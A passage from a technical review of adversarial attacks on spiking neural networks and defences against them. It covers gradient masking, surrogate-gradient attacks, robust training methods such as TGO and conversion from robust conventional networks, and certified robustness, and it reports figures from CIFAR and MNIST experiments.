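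Max pooling is also common in conventional networks, so this experiment doesn't isolate the effect of spikes. Some sparsity comes from the spiking neurons and remained after the swap. But spikes alone were evidently not enough for robustness, because Spiking-ResNets, another family of spiking networks in the same comparison, were mostly fragile. The 34-layer version kept only 1.6% accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-100.

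On CIFAR-100, SEW-ResNet50 beat SNN-RAT under the seven-step attack but lost to it under the one-step attack, and the researchers acknowledge that gradient masking (also called obfuscated gradients) may have influenced the comparison. They report that gradient sizes stayed stable, which they take as evidence against masking. They also call for stronger attacks designed for spiking networks with very sparse gradients, because the usual white-box attacks become ineffective against these networks.

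## How spiking networks fare against stronger attacks

Most of the evidence that spiking networks are robust comes from attacks that follow surrogate gradients, and a poor surrogate can make any spiking network look robust. When researchers tested the same kinds of network using attacks with better gradients, from 2020 on, most of the apparent robustness disappeared, though random spike codes were a partial exception.

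### Gradient masking

Gradient masking, in which attacks fail only because the gradients are uninformative, is also common in defences for conventional networks. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner re-examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference, all presented by their developers as able to withstand white-box attacks. Seven relied on gradient masking, and they broke six of these completely and one partly, while keeping to the limits on attack strength that the developers had set.

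They described three causes. Gradients are "shattered" when an operation has no derivative or a misleading one, and "stochastic" when the model makes random choices each time it runs. They vanish or explode when a very long chain of computation shrinks them to almost nothing or grows them without limit. A spiking network can have all three problems at once, because the derivative of a spike is zero almost everywhere, Poisson coding generates spikes at random, and the gradient has to pass back through every layer and time step.

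Athalye and colleagues proposed attacking models with shattered gradients by running the model normally but replacing the troublesome operation with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. Surrogate gradients do the same thing. The team found that slightly inaccurate gradients could still break defences, but that the attack often needed more iterations because each step was inexact. They used between 100 and 10,000 iterations, far more than the five or ten common in work on spiking networks.

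### Signs that an attack is failing

Athalye and colleagues also listed five results that should make a researcher suspect masking:

- A one-step attack succeeds more often than an iterative one, which probably means that the iterative attack got stuck.
- A black-box attack beats a white-box attack, although the white-box attacker knows everything the black-box attacker knows and more.
- An attack with an unlimited budget fails on some images, although it could replace them with anything.
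- Random sampling within the budget finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack finds none.
- A much larger budget doesn't raise the success rate.

The small spiking networks of El-Allami and colleagues stayed accurate at attack budgets large enough to erase most of a digit, which comes close to allowing an unlimited budget.

For random models, the standard remedy is to average. The attacker runs the model on the same image several times, each time with fresh random draws, and follows the mean of the gradients. This works because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

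∇ₓ E[L(f(t(x)), y)] = E[∇ₓ L(f(t(x)), y)]

Here t is the random transformation, such as Poisson coding, and E is the average over its draws. This method is called expectation over transformation. Averaging n independent draws reduces the noise in the estimated gradient by a factor of √n, so ten draws cut it to about a third and a hundred to a tenth.

A defence that shows none of the five signs may still be masking its gradients. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) criticised researchers for treating the list as a sufficient test. Evidence from outside the list can be even weaker. The study of sparse gradients described earlier cited stable gradient sizes, but these show only that the gradients don't vanish or explode, and gradients of normal size can still point in the wrong direction.

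### Better gradients, 2020 to 2025

The earliest attacks on spiking networks used gradients from a conventional network with the same weights. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring Adversarial Attack in Spiking Neural Networks with Spike-Compatible Gradient*, instead computed gradients in the spiking network itself, backpropagating through its layers and time steps. This removed the conversion error but left open which surrogate to use for the derivative of the spike function.

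The choice of surrogate can make a vulnerable network look robust. In *Attacking the Spike*, Xu, Mahmood and colleagues (2022) attacked the same networks with seven different surrogates, changing only the backward computation. They used Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that shortens its steps when progress stalls. Against a directly trained VGG-16 network on CIFAR-10, with a perturbation budget of 0.031 (about 8/255), the attack succeeded on 17.4% of correctly classified images with one surrogate and on 94.6% with another.

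The weak surrogate also produced one of the warning signs. When Xu and colleagues raised the perturbation budget fivefold on CIFAR-100, from 0.0062 to 0.031, the attack's success rate rose only from 17.8% to 19.7% with the weak surrogate, compared with a rise from 61.8% to 99.0% with the arctangent surrogate.

No surrogate was best in every test. The arctangent worked best in most of the CIFAR tests, but on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, the best was a piecewise exponential curve that had reached only 19.6% on the CIFAR-10 network. The choice of surrogate matters much less in training, where quite different shapes give similar accuracy, and this may be why the problem went unnoticed for so long.

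Bu, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Rate Gradient Approximation Attack Threats Deep Spiking Neural Networks*, attacked spiking networks without differentiating individual spikes. They first found that the networks relied almost entirely on firing rates, not spike timing. In trained VGG-11 networks, they randomly reordered the spikes each neuron sent, which destroys the timing but keeps the count. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by less than one percentage point in the directly trained networks and rose very slightly in a converted one. Even a network trained on event-camera recordings lost only 1.6 points.

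An attacker can treat each neuron as a smooth function from average input to average firing rate and compute gradients through that function. In a one-step attack at 8/255, this raised the success rate on a VGG-11 network without leak from 86.3% to 93.7%. With five steps of PGD, attacks using either kind of gradient succeeded on more than 99% of images. In 2024, Hao, Bu and colleagues combined gradients through firing rates with gradients through spike timing in an attack called HART.

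Lun, Feng and colleagues (2025) note in *Towards Effective and Sparse Adversarial Attack on Spiking Neural Networks* that an attacker who obtains a neuromorphic device may be able to read out its weights, but the device doesn't store the surrogate gradient used in training. Knowing that surrogate might not help much anyway. On a network trained with a triangular surrogate, a one-step attack using the same surrogate succeeded on 36.3% of images, while one using an arctangent surrogate succeeded on 68.1%.

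Their own surrogate is a bell curve fitted to the network under attack:

g = 1/(σ√(2π)) · exp(−(V − V_th − σ/2)² / (2σ²))

The width σ is the standard deviation of the membrane potentials as the network runs, so the curve widens when the potentials spread out and still covers most of the neurons. Most neurons are below their threshold, and the shift of σ/2 keeps them from dominating the gradient. This surrogate raised the one-step attack's success rate on the same network to 79.8%.

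Stronger attacks could add little against spiking networks with no special training. PGD at 8/255 fooled an ordinary spiking ResNet-18 with direct coding on 92.5% to 100% of CIFAR-10 images, depending on which of four gradients the attacker used.

An adversarially trained version of the network was, strangely, more vulnerable to a black-box attack than to a white-box one. At the small budget of 2/255, Lun and colleagues' white-box PGD attack succeeded on only 10.7% of correctly classified images. Square Attack, which uses no gradients but tries random changes and keeps those that help, succeeded on 44.8%. The network classified 90.65% of clean images correctly, so its robust accuracy was about 81% against PGD and 50% against Square Attack. Lun and colleagues attribute the difference to the network having trained against PGD at exactly this budget. That may be the reason, but a black-box attack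 beating a white-box one is also on Athalye's list. Auto-PGD succeeded more often than PGD, on 21.6% of the images, but still much less often than Square Attack.

### Fitting the surrogate to each neuron

Wang and colleagues set out to work out how sharp a surrogate should be. A narrower curve is more accurate but, as noted earlier, reaches fewer neurons. To measure how much of the gradient is lost, they defined the degree of vanishing for a neuron at distance x from its threshold:

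G(x) = ∫ g(t) dt, taken from −|x| to |x|

The total area under the surrogate g is 1, so G is the share of that area closer to the threshold than the neuron's membrane potential is. G is 0 when the potential is at the threshold and approaches 1 as the potential moves far from it. For the true derivative of a spike, G is 1 everywhere except at the threshold, so the gradient vanishes completely.

With the arctangent surrogate, G(x) = (2/π)·arctan(πα|x|/2), where α sets the sharpness. For a neuron whose potential is 0.5 below its threshold, G is 0.64 at α = 2, and the surrogate still has 29% of its peak height. At α = 10, G is 0.92 and only 1.6% of the peak height remains, so the neuron has almost no effect on the attacker's calculation.

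Wang and colleagues therefore choose the sharpest curve that keeps the average of G below a limit A. They prove that G flattens as the distance grows, for any surrogate that peaks at the threshold and falls away symmetrically. For a curve of that shape, the average of G can't exceed G at the average distance. This gives a simple rule:

α = ω / (average of |V − V_th|)

The constant ω depends on A and the type of curve, and is about 3.1 for an arctangent with A = 0.87. With that value, a neuron whose average distance from its threshold is 0.5 gets a sharpness of about 6, while one with an average distance of 0.1 gets about 31.

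The attack keeps a separate running average for every neuron, time step and image, and updates it as the image changes. It also adds a margin for neurons whose distance fluctuates a lot, which slightly widens their curves. Lun and colleagues' bell curve instead depends on statistics pooled over a batch of images.

The other half of the method concerns the step size. PGD looks only at the sign of each pixel's gradient and moves every pixel by the same amount. If inaccurate gradients keep changing sign, the pixel moves back and forth and gets nowhere. Wang and colleagues instead use

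step = clip(η·m/√v, −η, η)

where m is a running sum of recent gradients, v is a running sum of their squares, and η is the largest step allowed. When the signs alternate, the gradients cancel in m but not in v, so the pixel barely moves. When they agree, it moves by up to the full η. The clipping stops any one pixel from jumping too far.

### What the stronger attack found

Wang and colleagues tested the attack on adversarially trained networks, using 100 iterations at 8/255. The main target was a 19-layer SEW-ResNet with direct coding and four time steps, which classified 78.69% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly. Auto-PGD with the surrogate from training had a success rate of 75.38%. The new surrogate raised this to 84.06%, and adding the new step rule raised it to 88.44%. With the old surrogate, the new step rule lowered the rate slightly, to 75.11%.

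The paper doesn't define attack success, but its success rates seem to count errors among all test images, including those the network got wrong before the attack. Every rate on CIFAR10-DVS, a version of CIFAR-10 recorded with an event camera, is a whole multiple of 0.1%, as it would be if the denominator were a full test set of 1,000 recordings. The networks classified only 766 to 825 of them correctly, and dividing by those numbers usually wouldn't give multiples of 0.1%. If the rates do cover all test images, robust accuracy is 100% minus the success rate, and it fell from 24.6% to 11.6%. If they cover only correctly classified images, it fell from about 19% to 9%.

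The table gives robust accuracy on the first reading. SNN-RAT combines adversarial training with a constraint on the weights. The sparsity penalty encourages sparse gradients, and TRADES balances robustness against accuracy on clean inputs.

| Dataset and training | Clean accuracy | Auto-PGD, training surrogate | New surrogate and step rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 78.7% | 24.6% | 11.6% |
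| CIFAR-10, SNN-RAT | 80.0% | 29.2% | 13.6% |
| CIFAR-10, sparsity penalty | 77.9% | 39.2% | 23.0% |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 81.1% | 33.7% | 20.4% |
| CIFAR-100, adversarial training | 51.9% | 11.8% | 6.8% |
| CIFAR10-DVS, adversarial training | 79.7% | 63.9% | 50.9% |
| CIFAR10-DVS, TRADES | 76.6% | 65.8% | 63.2% |

On CIFAR-10, between a third and a half of the measured robustness was an artefact of the weaker attack, except in the first two networks, where it was slightly more than half. The event-camera networks held up much better. It isn't clear how much of this difference is real, because the attack changed the recordings after software had gathered the events into frames, and the network was also different.

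Testing with the weaker attack could also put networks in the wrong order of robustness. With the training surrogate and the new step rule, SEW-ResNets of 19, 31 and 43 layers appeared to grow more robust with depth, at 24.9%, 25.7% and 28.2%. With the adaptive surrogate, the 43-layer network was the least robust, at 8.6%. Deeper networks chain more surrogates together, which presumably made the weaker attack's gradients worse.

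The estimate of robust accuracy changed most for the network with parallel spiking neurons, a recent design that computes all time steps at once, has no reset, and learns a separate threshold for each step. Attacks succeeded 78.62% of the time with the training surrogate and 98.56% with the adaptive one, so measured robust accuracy fell from 21.4% to 1.4%. HART succeeded only about 44% of the time because its derivation assumes a different kind of neuron, so testing with HART alone would have put robust accuracy above 55%.

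Even the new figures are upper limits on robustness. Wang and colleagues found that their attack began to converge only at around 1,000 iterations, ten times as many as in the main tests. A wider safety margin in the surrogate also raised the attack's success rate on the main network from 88.44% to 89.30%.

It is still unclear which older attack is strongest. In these tests, the rate-based gradient and Lun's bell curve both did worse than the plain training surrogate. Wang and colleagues suggest that earlier comparisons, which used ten iterations of PGD, favored attacks that make quick early progress. But Lun and colleagues had also run Auto-PGD against their adversarially trained network, and there the bell curve won by 71.9% to 41.4%. The two teams trained their networks differently, so the ranking probably depends on the target. The safest course is to run several attacks and count an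 image as robust only if all of them fail.

### Random spikes as an exception

Poisson coding was more robust than direct coding. Against an adversarially trained network with Poisson-coded input, HART succeeded 63.60% of the time, slightly more often than Wang's surrogate (62.84%). The network's robust accuracy under HART was therefore 36.4%, about three times that of the directly coded network, but its clean accuracy was seven points lower.

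The attackers averaged the gradient over ten draws of the spikes at each iteration, which makes this a better test than most earlier ones, but they also halved the number of iterations to 50. Averaging ten draws still leaves about a third of the noise in each gradient, and these results don't show how far a hundred draws and a thousand iterations would lower the figure.

Earlier results hint that the noise protects the network partly by making the attacker's gradients less reliable. Bu and colleagues attacked a Poisson-coded VGG-11 that had no robust training. A one-step attack with standard surrogate gradients succeeded on 55.0% of images, but five steps of PGD succeeded on only 51.9%, even though more steps should normally make an attack stronger. The success rate of their one-step rate-based attack also rose from 58.0% to 60.5% when they ran the network for twice as many time steps while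 computing the gradient, which averages out some of the randomness. Poisson coding may well give some real robustness, but how much is still uncertain.

### Networks trained with local rules

Some researchers train spiking networks without ordinary backpropagation because they consider it biologically implausible and inefficient to run on a chip. Backpropagation sends the error backwards through the same weights that carried the signal forwards. Feedback alignment sends it through fixed random weights instead, and the forward weights gradually adapt so that this feedback can train the network. More local methods send the error straight from the output to each layer, or give each layer its own error signal.

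Lin and Sengupta (2025), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Spiking Neural Networks Trained by Local Learning*, found that locally trained networks looked more robust than networks trained with backpropagation. However, the attacks computed their gradients using the same local rules, including their random weights. These gradients can train a network but don't reliably show how its output depends on the pixels.

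Lin and Sengupta fixed this easily by copying the trained weights into an identical network and computing the gradients there by backpropagation. The resulting attacks were much stronger on MNIST and CIFAR-10, against both spiking and conventional networks. They call random feedback a new source of gradient masking outside Athalye's three categories, but one of those categories, "shattered" gradients, already includes incorrect gradients. A white-box attacker also has the real weights, and so has no reason to compute gradients with the random ones.

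They also report that their one-step attack did more damage to conventional networks than to spiking ones, and attribute the difference to the coarse, discrete activity of spikes. But the attacker had exact gradients for the conventional networks and only surrogate gradients for the spiking ones. Given Xu and Wang's results, the difference is weak evidence that spiking networks are more robust.

### Comparison with conventional networks

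In 2018, Athalye and colleagues measured a robust accuracy of 47% on CIFAR-10 for a conventional network with adversarial training, at practically the same budget. Conventional training methods have improved since then, but none of Wang's CIFAR-10 networks reaches even 47%. The best directly coded one kept 23.0%, and the Poisson-coded one 36.4%.

Xu and colleagues trained a spiking ResNet-18 with a method that had given leading results for conventional networks. The method adds millions of training images produced by a diffusion model, a type of image generator. The spiking network classified only 66.8% of clean images correctly, and attacks using the best surrogate fooled it on 56.0% of those. Its robust accuracy was therefore about 29%, again below that of the conventional network from 2018.

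These gaps don't prove that spikes make a network fragile. Wang's networks were trained against five steps of PGD with an ordinary surrogate gradient, an attack now known to be weak. Training against a stronger attack might make the same architecture considerably more robust, though each training step would take more computation.

A fair comparison between a spiking and a conventional network would use the same architecture, number of weights and training images, including any synthetic ones. The two networks should also have similar clean accuracy. The attacks should be equally thorough, which may require different settings for each network. A conventional network provides exact gradients, so 100 iterations may be plenty, whereas attacking a spiking network may take 1,000 iterations and an adaptive surrogate gradient. Both attack success rates should be calculated on the same images.

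Bu and colleagues came closest to such a comparison. They trained seven VGG-11 networks on CIFAR-10, six spiking and one conventional with its values rounded to a few levels. Under one-step attacks using standard surrogate gradients, the spiking networks were about as easy to fool as the conventional one. When the attacks used rate-based gradients, all six spiking networks were easier to fool than the conventional one. The networks had no robust training and the attack was simple, but the result is the opposite of what we would expect if spiking networks were intrinsically robust.

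### Old claims under the new attacks

Those six spiking networks differed in how much their neurons leaked, so the experiment also tested Sharmin's claim that leak adds robustness, and the results showed no such benefit. Lun and colleagues reached a similar result with still images. At 2/255, the strongest of their PGD attacks succeeded on 79.7% of images against a leaky network, whose neurons kept a quarter of their potential from one step to the next, and on 68.2% against a network whose neurons kept all of it.

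Leak did seem to help on event-camera recordings. An attacker switching individual pixels on or off had to change a median of 402 pixels to fool the leaky network, compared with about 106 for the one without leak. This fits the earlier point that leak helps against brief disturbances but not against persistent ones, such as those in a still image.

The evidence on short time windows is mixed. Wang's directly coded network was more robust with eight steps than with four (20.3% compared with 11.6%), whereas Sharmin found an advantage for shorter windows. Sharmin's networks used Poisson coding and many more steps, so the two results don't strictly conflict.

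The 40.55% robust accuracy reported for an undefended SEW-ResNet50 now looks doubtful. Xu and colleagues attacked an undefended SEW-ResNet18 at the same budget and succeeded on 93.0% of correctly classified CIFAR-10 images with their best surrogate, but on only 64.3% with their worst. The deeper network might be more robust, but seven steps of PGD with a single surrogate aren't enough to show that. Two training methods designed for spiking networks did even worse, with attacks using the best surrogate fooling the resulting CIFAR-10 networks on 98.5% and 100% of images.

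El-Allami's claims about thresholds and time windows on MNIST still need a retest with modern surrogate gradients. So does time-to-first-spike coding, including the early-exit method of Ding and colleagues. Xu tested only direct coding, while Bu, Lun and Wang tested direct coding, Poisson coding and event-camera frames. The shuffling experiment suggests that the lack of tests on time-to-first-spike coding matters, because the networks these attacks broke hardly used spike timing.

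## Training spiking networks for robustness and proving guarantees

Without robust training, a directly coded spiking network has almost no defence against a white-box attacker. *Robust Spiking Neural Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* reports that a spiking WideResNet-16 classified 93.3% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, but none after seven steps of PGD at 8/255. Training the same network on attacked images raised its accuracy under this attack to 21.2%. Researchers have tried to improve on this by constraining the weights, gradients or neurons, or by starting from a robust conventional network. A few have tried to prove that no attack within a given perturbation limit can succeed.

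### Attacked images and steadier weights

Adversarial training takes a lot of computation for spiking networks because every attack step has to cover all the time steps, so researchers tend to use weak attacks. The WideResNet-16 was trained against only two steps of PGD at 2/255, and a 40-step attack at 8/255 cut its accuracy to 12.9%.

Regularised adversarial training, the method behind SNN-RAT, also limits how much each layer can enlarge a disturbance by pushing its weight matrix towards being orthogonal. An orthogonal matrix rotates or reflects its input without lengthening it, so a small disturbance stays small. The idea comes from conventional networks. It controls only the weights, so a neuron's output can still jump when a small disturbance pushes it across its firing threshold.

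In *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks Through Conversion*, Özdenizci and Legenstein (2023) retested the published SNN-RAT models. They first reproduced the original result, a robust accuracy of 21.16% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 under seven steps of PGD with the surrogate gradient used in training. They then repeated the attack with 19 ways of computing the gradient and counted an image as robust only if the model classified it correctly every time. Robust accuracy fell to 13.47%, and a version of Auto-PGD that targeted each wrong class in turn lowered it to 7.69%.

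### Penalising dense gradients

A sparsity penalty acts on the gradient of the network's output with respect to the pixels. For a small budget, an attacker can raise the loss by at most about

ε · Σ |∂L/∂xᵢ|

where the sum runs over all pixel values. Fewer and smaller gradients make this limit lower, provided that the gradients describe the network accurately. In a spiking network they come from a surrogate, so the penalty may partly hide weaknesses from the attacker.

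The penalty does little without adversarial training. A WideResNet-16 trained on CIFAR-100 with the penalty alone kept 0.3% accuracy under 40 steps of PGD. Adding the penalty to adversarial training raised accuracy under that attack from 6.7% to 9.8% but lowered clean accuracy from 68.6% to 62.8%. Some of the benefit seems real, because the adaptive-surrogate attack described earlier cut the penalised CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 23.0% but still left it ahead of the other directly coded networks.

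### Threshold Guarding Optimization

Threshold Guarding Optimization (TGO), the method proposed in *Robust Spiking Neural Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, moves membrane potentials away from the threshold and makes the neurons fire at random. The argument for it starts with the largest change that an attacker can cause in the network's outputs f:

R(x) = max ‖f(x + εδ) − f(x)‖², over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ 1

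If f is smooth and ε is small, then

R(x) ≤ ε²·‖J(x)‖² + smaller terms

J is the Jacobian, the matrix of how fast each output changes with each pixel, and ‖J‖ is the largest factor by which J can stretch a disturbance. In a spiking network, J contains products of weights and surrogate gradients. The surrogate gradient peaks at the firing threshold, so the neurons whose membrane potentials are closest to the threshold add most to J, and moving those potentials away from it lowers the bound.

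But a spiking network's actual output changes in jumps, and the bound applies only to the smooth approximation that the attacker uses to compute gradients. A smaller bound could therefore mean that the network is more robust or only that the gradients are less informative.

The researchers also calculate how easily random disturbances flip a neuron between firing and silence. If the disturbance to the potential V has a standard deviation of σ, then

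P(flip) = 1 − Φ(|V − V_th| / σ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. With σ = 0.1, a neuron 0.05 from its threshold flips 31% of the time, and one 0.3 away flips about 0.1% of the time. This supports moving potentials away, although an attacker's disturbances are not random.

TGO does so by adding a penalty to the loss:

total loss = classification loss + λ · Σ over layers of the average of max(0, m − |V − V_th|)

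The margin m sets how far from the threshold the penalty reaches. With m = 0.5 and a threshold of 1, a potential of 0.9 adds 0.4 to the average, while a potential of 1.6 adds nothing. The weight λ starts at zero and rises smoothly during training, because a large penalty at the start interferes with learning. In the researchers' measurements, TGO reduced the number of neurons near the threshold by about 40%.

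A greater distance from the threshold doesn't guarantee fewer flips, because a network can also spread out its potentials by using larger weights, which enlarge the attacker's disturbances. *MPD-SGR* (2025), which regularises surrogate gradients through the distribution of membrane potentials, may have a similar weakness, because an attacker can choose a wider surrogate that still reaches the neurons that training has moved away from the threshold.

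Some neurons stay close to the threshold because the classification depends on them. For these, TGO adds fresh Gaussian noise with a variance of 0.4 to the potential at every time step, so that the neuron fires with probability

P(spike) = Φ((V − V_th) / σ)

At the threshold, a shift of 0.02 in the potential now changes the firing probability by about 1.3 percentage points, whereas without noise it could switch the spike on or off. More noise makes neurons within one standard deviation of the threshold less sensitive to such shifts, but it makes neurons further away more sensitive.

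The table gives the results for WideResNet-16 on CIFAR-10, with all attacks at 8/255.

| Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 40 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.3% | 14.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary + TGO | 88.8% | 51.4% | 11.7% | 0.45% |
| Adversarial | 91.3% | 39.1% | 21.2% | 12.9% |
| Adversarial + TGO | 88.2% | 63.0% | 42.5% | 20.1% |
| Regularised adversarial | 91.4% | 42.0% | 23.9% | 14.2% |
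| Regularised adversarial + TGO | 87.3% | 69.2% | 54.6% | 33.1% |

Adding TGO to regularised adversarial training more than doubled robust accuracy under the 40-step attack. With TGO alone, the network classified half the images correctly under a one-step attack but almost none under the 40-step attack. Even the best network's accuracy fell five percentage points between 20 and 40 steps, so a longer attack would probably lower it further.

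A harder test on CIFAR-100 suggests that TGO mostly makes attacks take more steps to succeed. The researchers combined TGO and the sparsity penalty separately with adversarial training, then attacked both with Auto-PGD, averaging the gradient over three draws of the noise. After seven steps, TGO scored 18.9% and the sparsity penalty 14.5%, but after 40 steps they scored 7.5% and 7.2%. Under a PGD attack aimed at several wrong classes, TGO's lead likewise shrank from more than four points to less than 0.1. Averaging over three draws still leaves 58% of the noise in the gradient, so even these scores may be too high.

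The researchers also tested the two parts of TGO separately, on a VGG-11 with regularised adversarial training. Under 40 steps of PGD on CIFAR-100, the network's accuracy was 6.9% without TGO, 6.2% with the threshold penalty, 9.1% with noisy neurons and 9.3% with both. The penalty lowered clean accuracy by about six points and did not improve robustness against this attack on its own. Nearly all the gain came from the noise, which fits poorly with the theory that neurons near the threshold cause the vulnerability. An independent retest would need many more samples of the noise and a surrogate fitted to each neuron.

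### Random leaks

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Random heterogeneous spiking neural network for adversarial defense*, randomize each neuron's leak by drawing a new decay factor between 0 and 1 at every time step. The network therefore differs slightly from the one an attack was built on. The design copies the variety of the brain's neurons and the variability of their responses.

Only random decay factors improved robustness. The researchers trained SEW-ResNet19 networks on CIFAR-10 with regularised adversarial training and attacked them with 50 steps of Auto-PGD at 8/255, averaging results over ten draws for the random network. Robust accuracy was 26.4% when every neuron had the same fixed decay factor, 26.5% when each neuron learned its own fixed factor, and 38.7% when the factors were random.

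However, the random network did slightly worse than the fixed one under 50 steps of ordinary PGD, at 40.4% compared with 41.1%. Its advantage came from Auto-PGD being much less effective against it. Random draws may distort the loss comparisons that Auto-PGD uses to measure progress. In another of the team's tests, AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, also did worse than ten-step PGD against the random network. These are signs that the attacks were not working properly, and the 38.7% still needs to be retested with a surrogate adapted to the network.

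### Time steps as an ensemble

A spiking network usually averages its outputs over several time steps, so one can treat it as a group of classifiers that share their weights. Wang, Zhao and colleagues, in *Boosting the Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off of SNNs by Robust Temporal Self-Ensemble*, train these classifiers to resist attacks on one another. At each round of training, the algorithm picks a time step m at random, builds an attacked image x′ₘ against the output at that step, and minimises

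(1/T) · Σₜ { KL[pₜ(x) ‖ y] + γ · KL[pₜ(x) ‖ pₜ(x′ₘ)] }

Here pₜ is the set of class probabilities at step t, and KL measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The first term rewards correct answers on the clean image. The second penalises any time step whose answer changes on the attacked image, and γ balances the two.

The team tested SEW-ResNet19 networks with four time steps, using FGSM, PGD, Auto-PGD and the gradient-free Square Attack at 8/255. They tried both surrogate and rate-based gradients and reported the lowest accuracy under any attack. They trained all the networks on attacks at 8/255, so their clean accuracy is lower than that of the networks above.

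| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, worst attack | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 79.0% | 26.9% | 51.8% | 13.1% |
| Regularised adversarial | 80.2% | 31.7% | 55.0% | 17.3% |
| Adversarial + sparsity penalty | 78.6% | 41.2% | 51.7% | 18.6% |
| TRADES | 81.8% | 34.7% | 57.0% | 17.4% |
| Self-ensemble | 81.9% | 36.4% | 59.5% | 17.8% |
| Self-ensemble + sparsity penalty | 80.9% | 40.3% | 58.1% | 20.0% |

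The self-ensemble improved on TRADES by 1.7 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.4 on CIFAR-100. TRADES has a very similar loss but treats the output as a whole. The sparsity penalty made a larger difference. Spiking networks have a small practical advantage here because their time steps provide an ensemble without extra weights, though conventional networks can also form ensembles.

Square Attack sometimes lowered accuracy more than FGSM and PGD in these tests, which the team took as a sign of gradient masking. The adaptive-surrogate attack later reduced the CIFAR-10 accuracy of similar networks trained with the four older methods to between 11.6% and 23.0%, far below the figures in this table. The self-ensemble's score would probably fall under that attack too.

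### Collapse during training

In *Robustify Spiking Neural Networks via Dominant Singular Deflation Under Heterogeneous Training Vulnerability*, Zhang, Hu and Min (2026) found that one training update on data from a slightly different distribution can make a directly coded spiking network collapse. *Towards Robust Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) similarly reports that replacing one randomly chosen batch per epoch with images attacked by FGSM was enough to cause a collapse.

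Both papers attribute the problem to sharp curvature in the loss. They trace this curvature to direct coding, which repeats the same input at every time step, and to backpropagation through time, which multiplies gradients across the steps. According to the 2025 analysis, this multiplication can increase the largest curvature by a factor on the order of T·exp(2T) for T time steps. Going from four steps to eight would make that factor about 6,000 times larger.

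Dominant singular deflation removes the strongest component of each gradient before the weights change. Any gradient matrix G is a sum of simple patterns σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ, with σ₁ the largest strength, and in its simplest form the method uses

G′ = G − σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ

This stops one direction from dominating the update, and the method has no settings to tune. Zhang and colleagues report that it prevents the collapse and also makes networks more robust than the main alternatives do. The two effects need separate tests, because the curvature describes what happens when the weights change, while an adversarial example changes only the pixels. The collapse experiment tests whether training is stable and provides little evidence of how the trained network would fare against a strong attack.

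### Starting from a robust conventional network

Özdenizci and Legenstein avoid most of the computation needed to adversarially train a spiking network by starting with a conventional one. They train the conventional network against ten-step PGD attacks, copy its weights into a spiking network, and set each layer's threshold from the inputs its neurons receive. They then fine-tune the weights and thresholds together using a one-step attack, which takes little computation.

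A converted network's robustness comes mainly from its conventional parent. On CIFAR-10, a spiking VGG-11 converted from an adversarially trained parent kept 13.2% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD at 8/255 with all 19 gradients. One converted from an ordinary parent and fine-tuned the same way kept 0.7%, and a spiking network trained from scratch with the same robust loss kept 6.7%.

Comparing parent and copy also gives a fairly direct test of whether spikes help:

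| Parent's training (2/255) | Conventional parent | Spiking copy, training surrogate | Spiking copy, all 19 gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 21.2% | 37.4% | 13.2% |
| TRADES | 32.9% | 62.0% | 19.7% |

The spiking copy of the TRADES network looks almost twice as robust as its parent when the attack uses only the training surrogate, but it is considerably less robust when the attack uses all 19 gradients. The attacks on the two networks are not exactly equivalent, but Özdenizci and Legenstein found no white-box advantage for spiking networks.

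The spiking copy did resist a black-box attack better than its adversarially trained parent. After 5,000 queries by Square Attack, the copy kept 50.2% and the parent 33.0%. A spiking network's output moves in jumps, so the small improvements Square Attack looks for may not register. The white-box results prove that many more adversarial images exist than Square Attack found. Spikes may therefore slow a search by trial and error, which has some practical value if the attacker can't obtain the weights.

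### Surviving an attack and proving there is none

A certificate is a proof that no change within a stated radius alters the network's answer for a particular image. It covers attacks that nobody has invented yet, whereas a failed 50-step attack shows only that one search didn't find a change that alters the answer. But a certificate doesn't cover changes outside its radius or show that the answer is correct.

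One way to certify robustness is to track ranges of values through the network. If each pixel can vary by up to ε, one can calculate the lowest and highest potential each neuron could reach. If both are on the same side of the firing threshold, it is certain whether the neuron fires. Otherwise, the calculation for the next layer must allow for both possibilities. The prediction is proven robust if the correct class still has the highest score in the worst case. The ranges tend to widen with every layer and time step, so the method often proves nothing about large networks.

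In *Toward Robust Spiking Neural Network Against Adversarial Perturbation*, Liang, Xu and colleagues (2022) adapted two such methods to spiking neurons and trained networks to keep the ranges narrow. They report reducing errors under attack by up to 37.7%, with a 3.7% loss in clean accuracy. The 37.7% figure measures the reduction in errors under attack, not the share of images with a proof. According to Özdenizci and Legenstein, the work covered only variants of MNIST.

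Randomised smoothing, the majority vote over noisy copies described earlier, gives certificates for larger networks because it treats the classifier as a black box. Let p_a be the winning class's share of the votes and p_b the runner-up's. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, the majority answer stays the same for every change whose length (the square root of the sum of squares) is below

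R = (σ/2)·[Φ⁻¹(p_a) − Φ⁻¹(p_b)]

The proof works because the cloud of noisy copies around an image overlaps heavily with the cloud around a slightly shifted version, so no classifier could give very different proportions of answers on the two. With σ = 0.25, p_a = 0.9 and p_b = 0.1, the radius is 0.32. Because p_a can't be calculated exactly, the method runs the classifier on many noisy copies and uses a cautious lower estimate. The certificate therefore has a small, known chance of being wrong.

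### Certificates for rate-coded networks

Mukhoty, AlQuabeh and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness for Rate Encoded Spiking Neural Networks*, replaced the Gaussian noise with the random spikes of rate coding. They measured an attack by its L1 size, the sum of the absolute changes to all pixel values, which range from 0 to 1.

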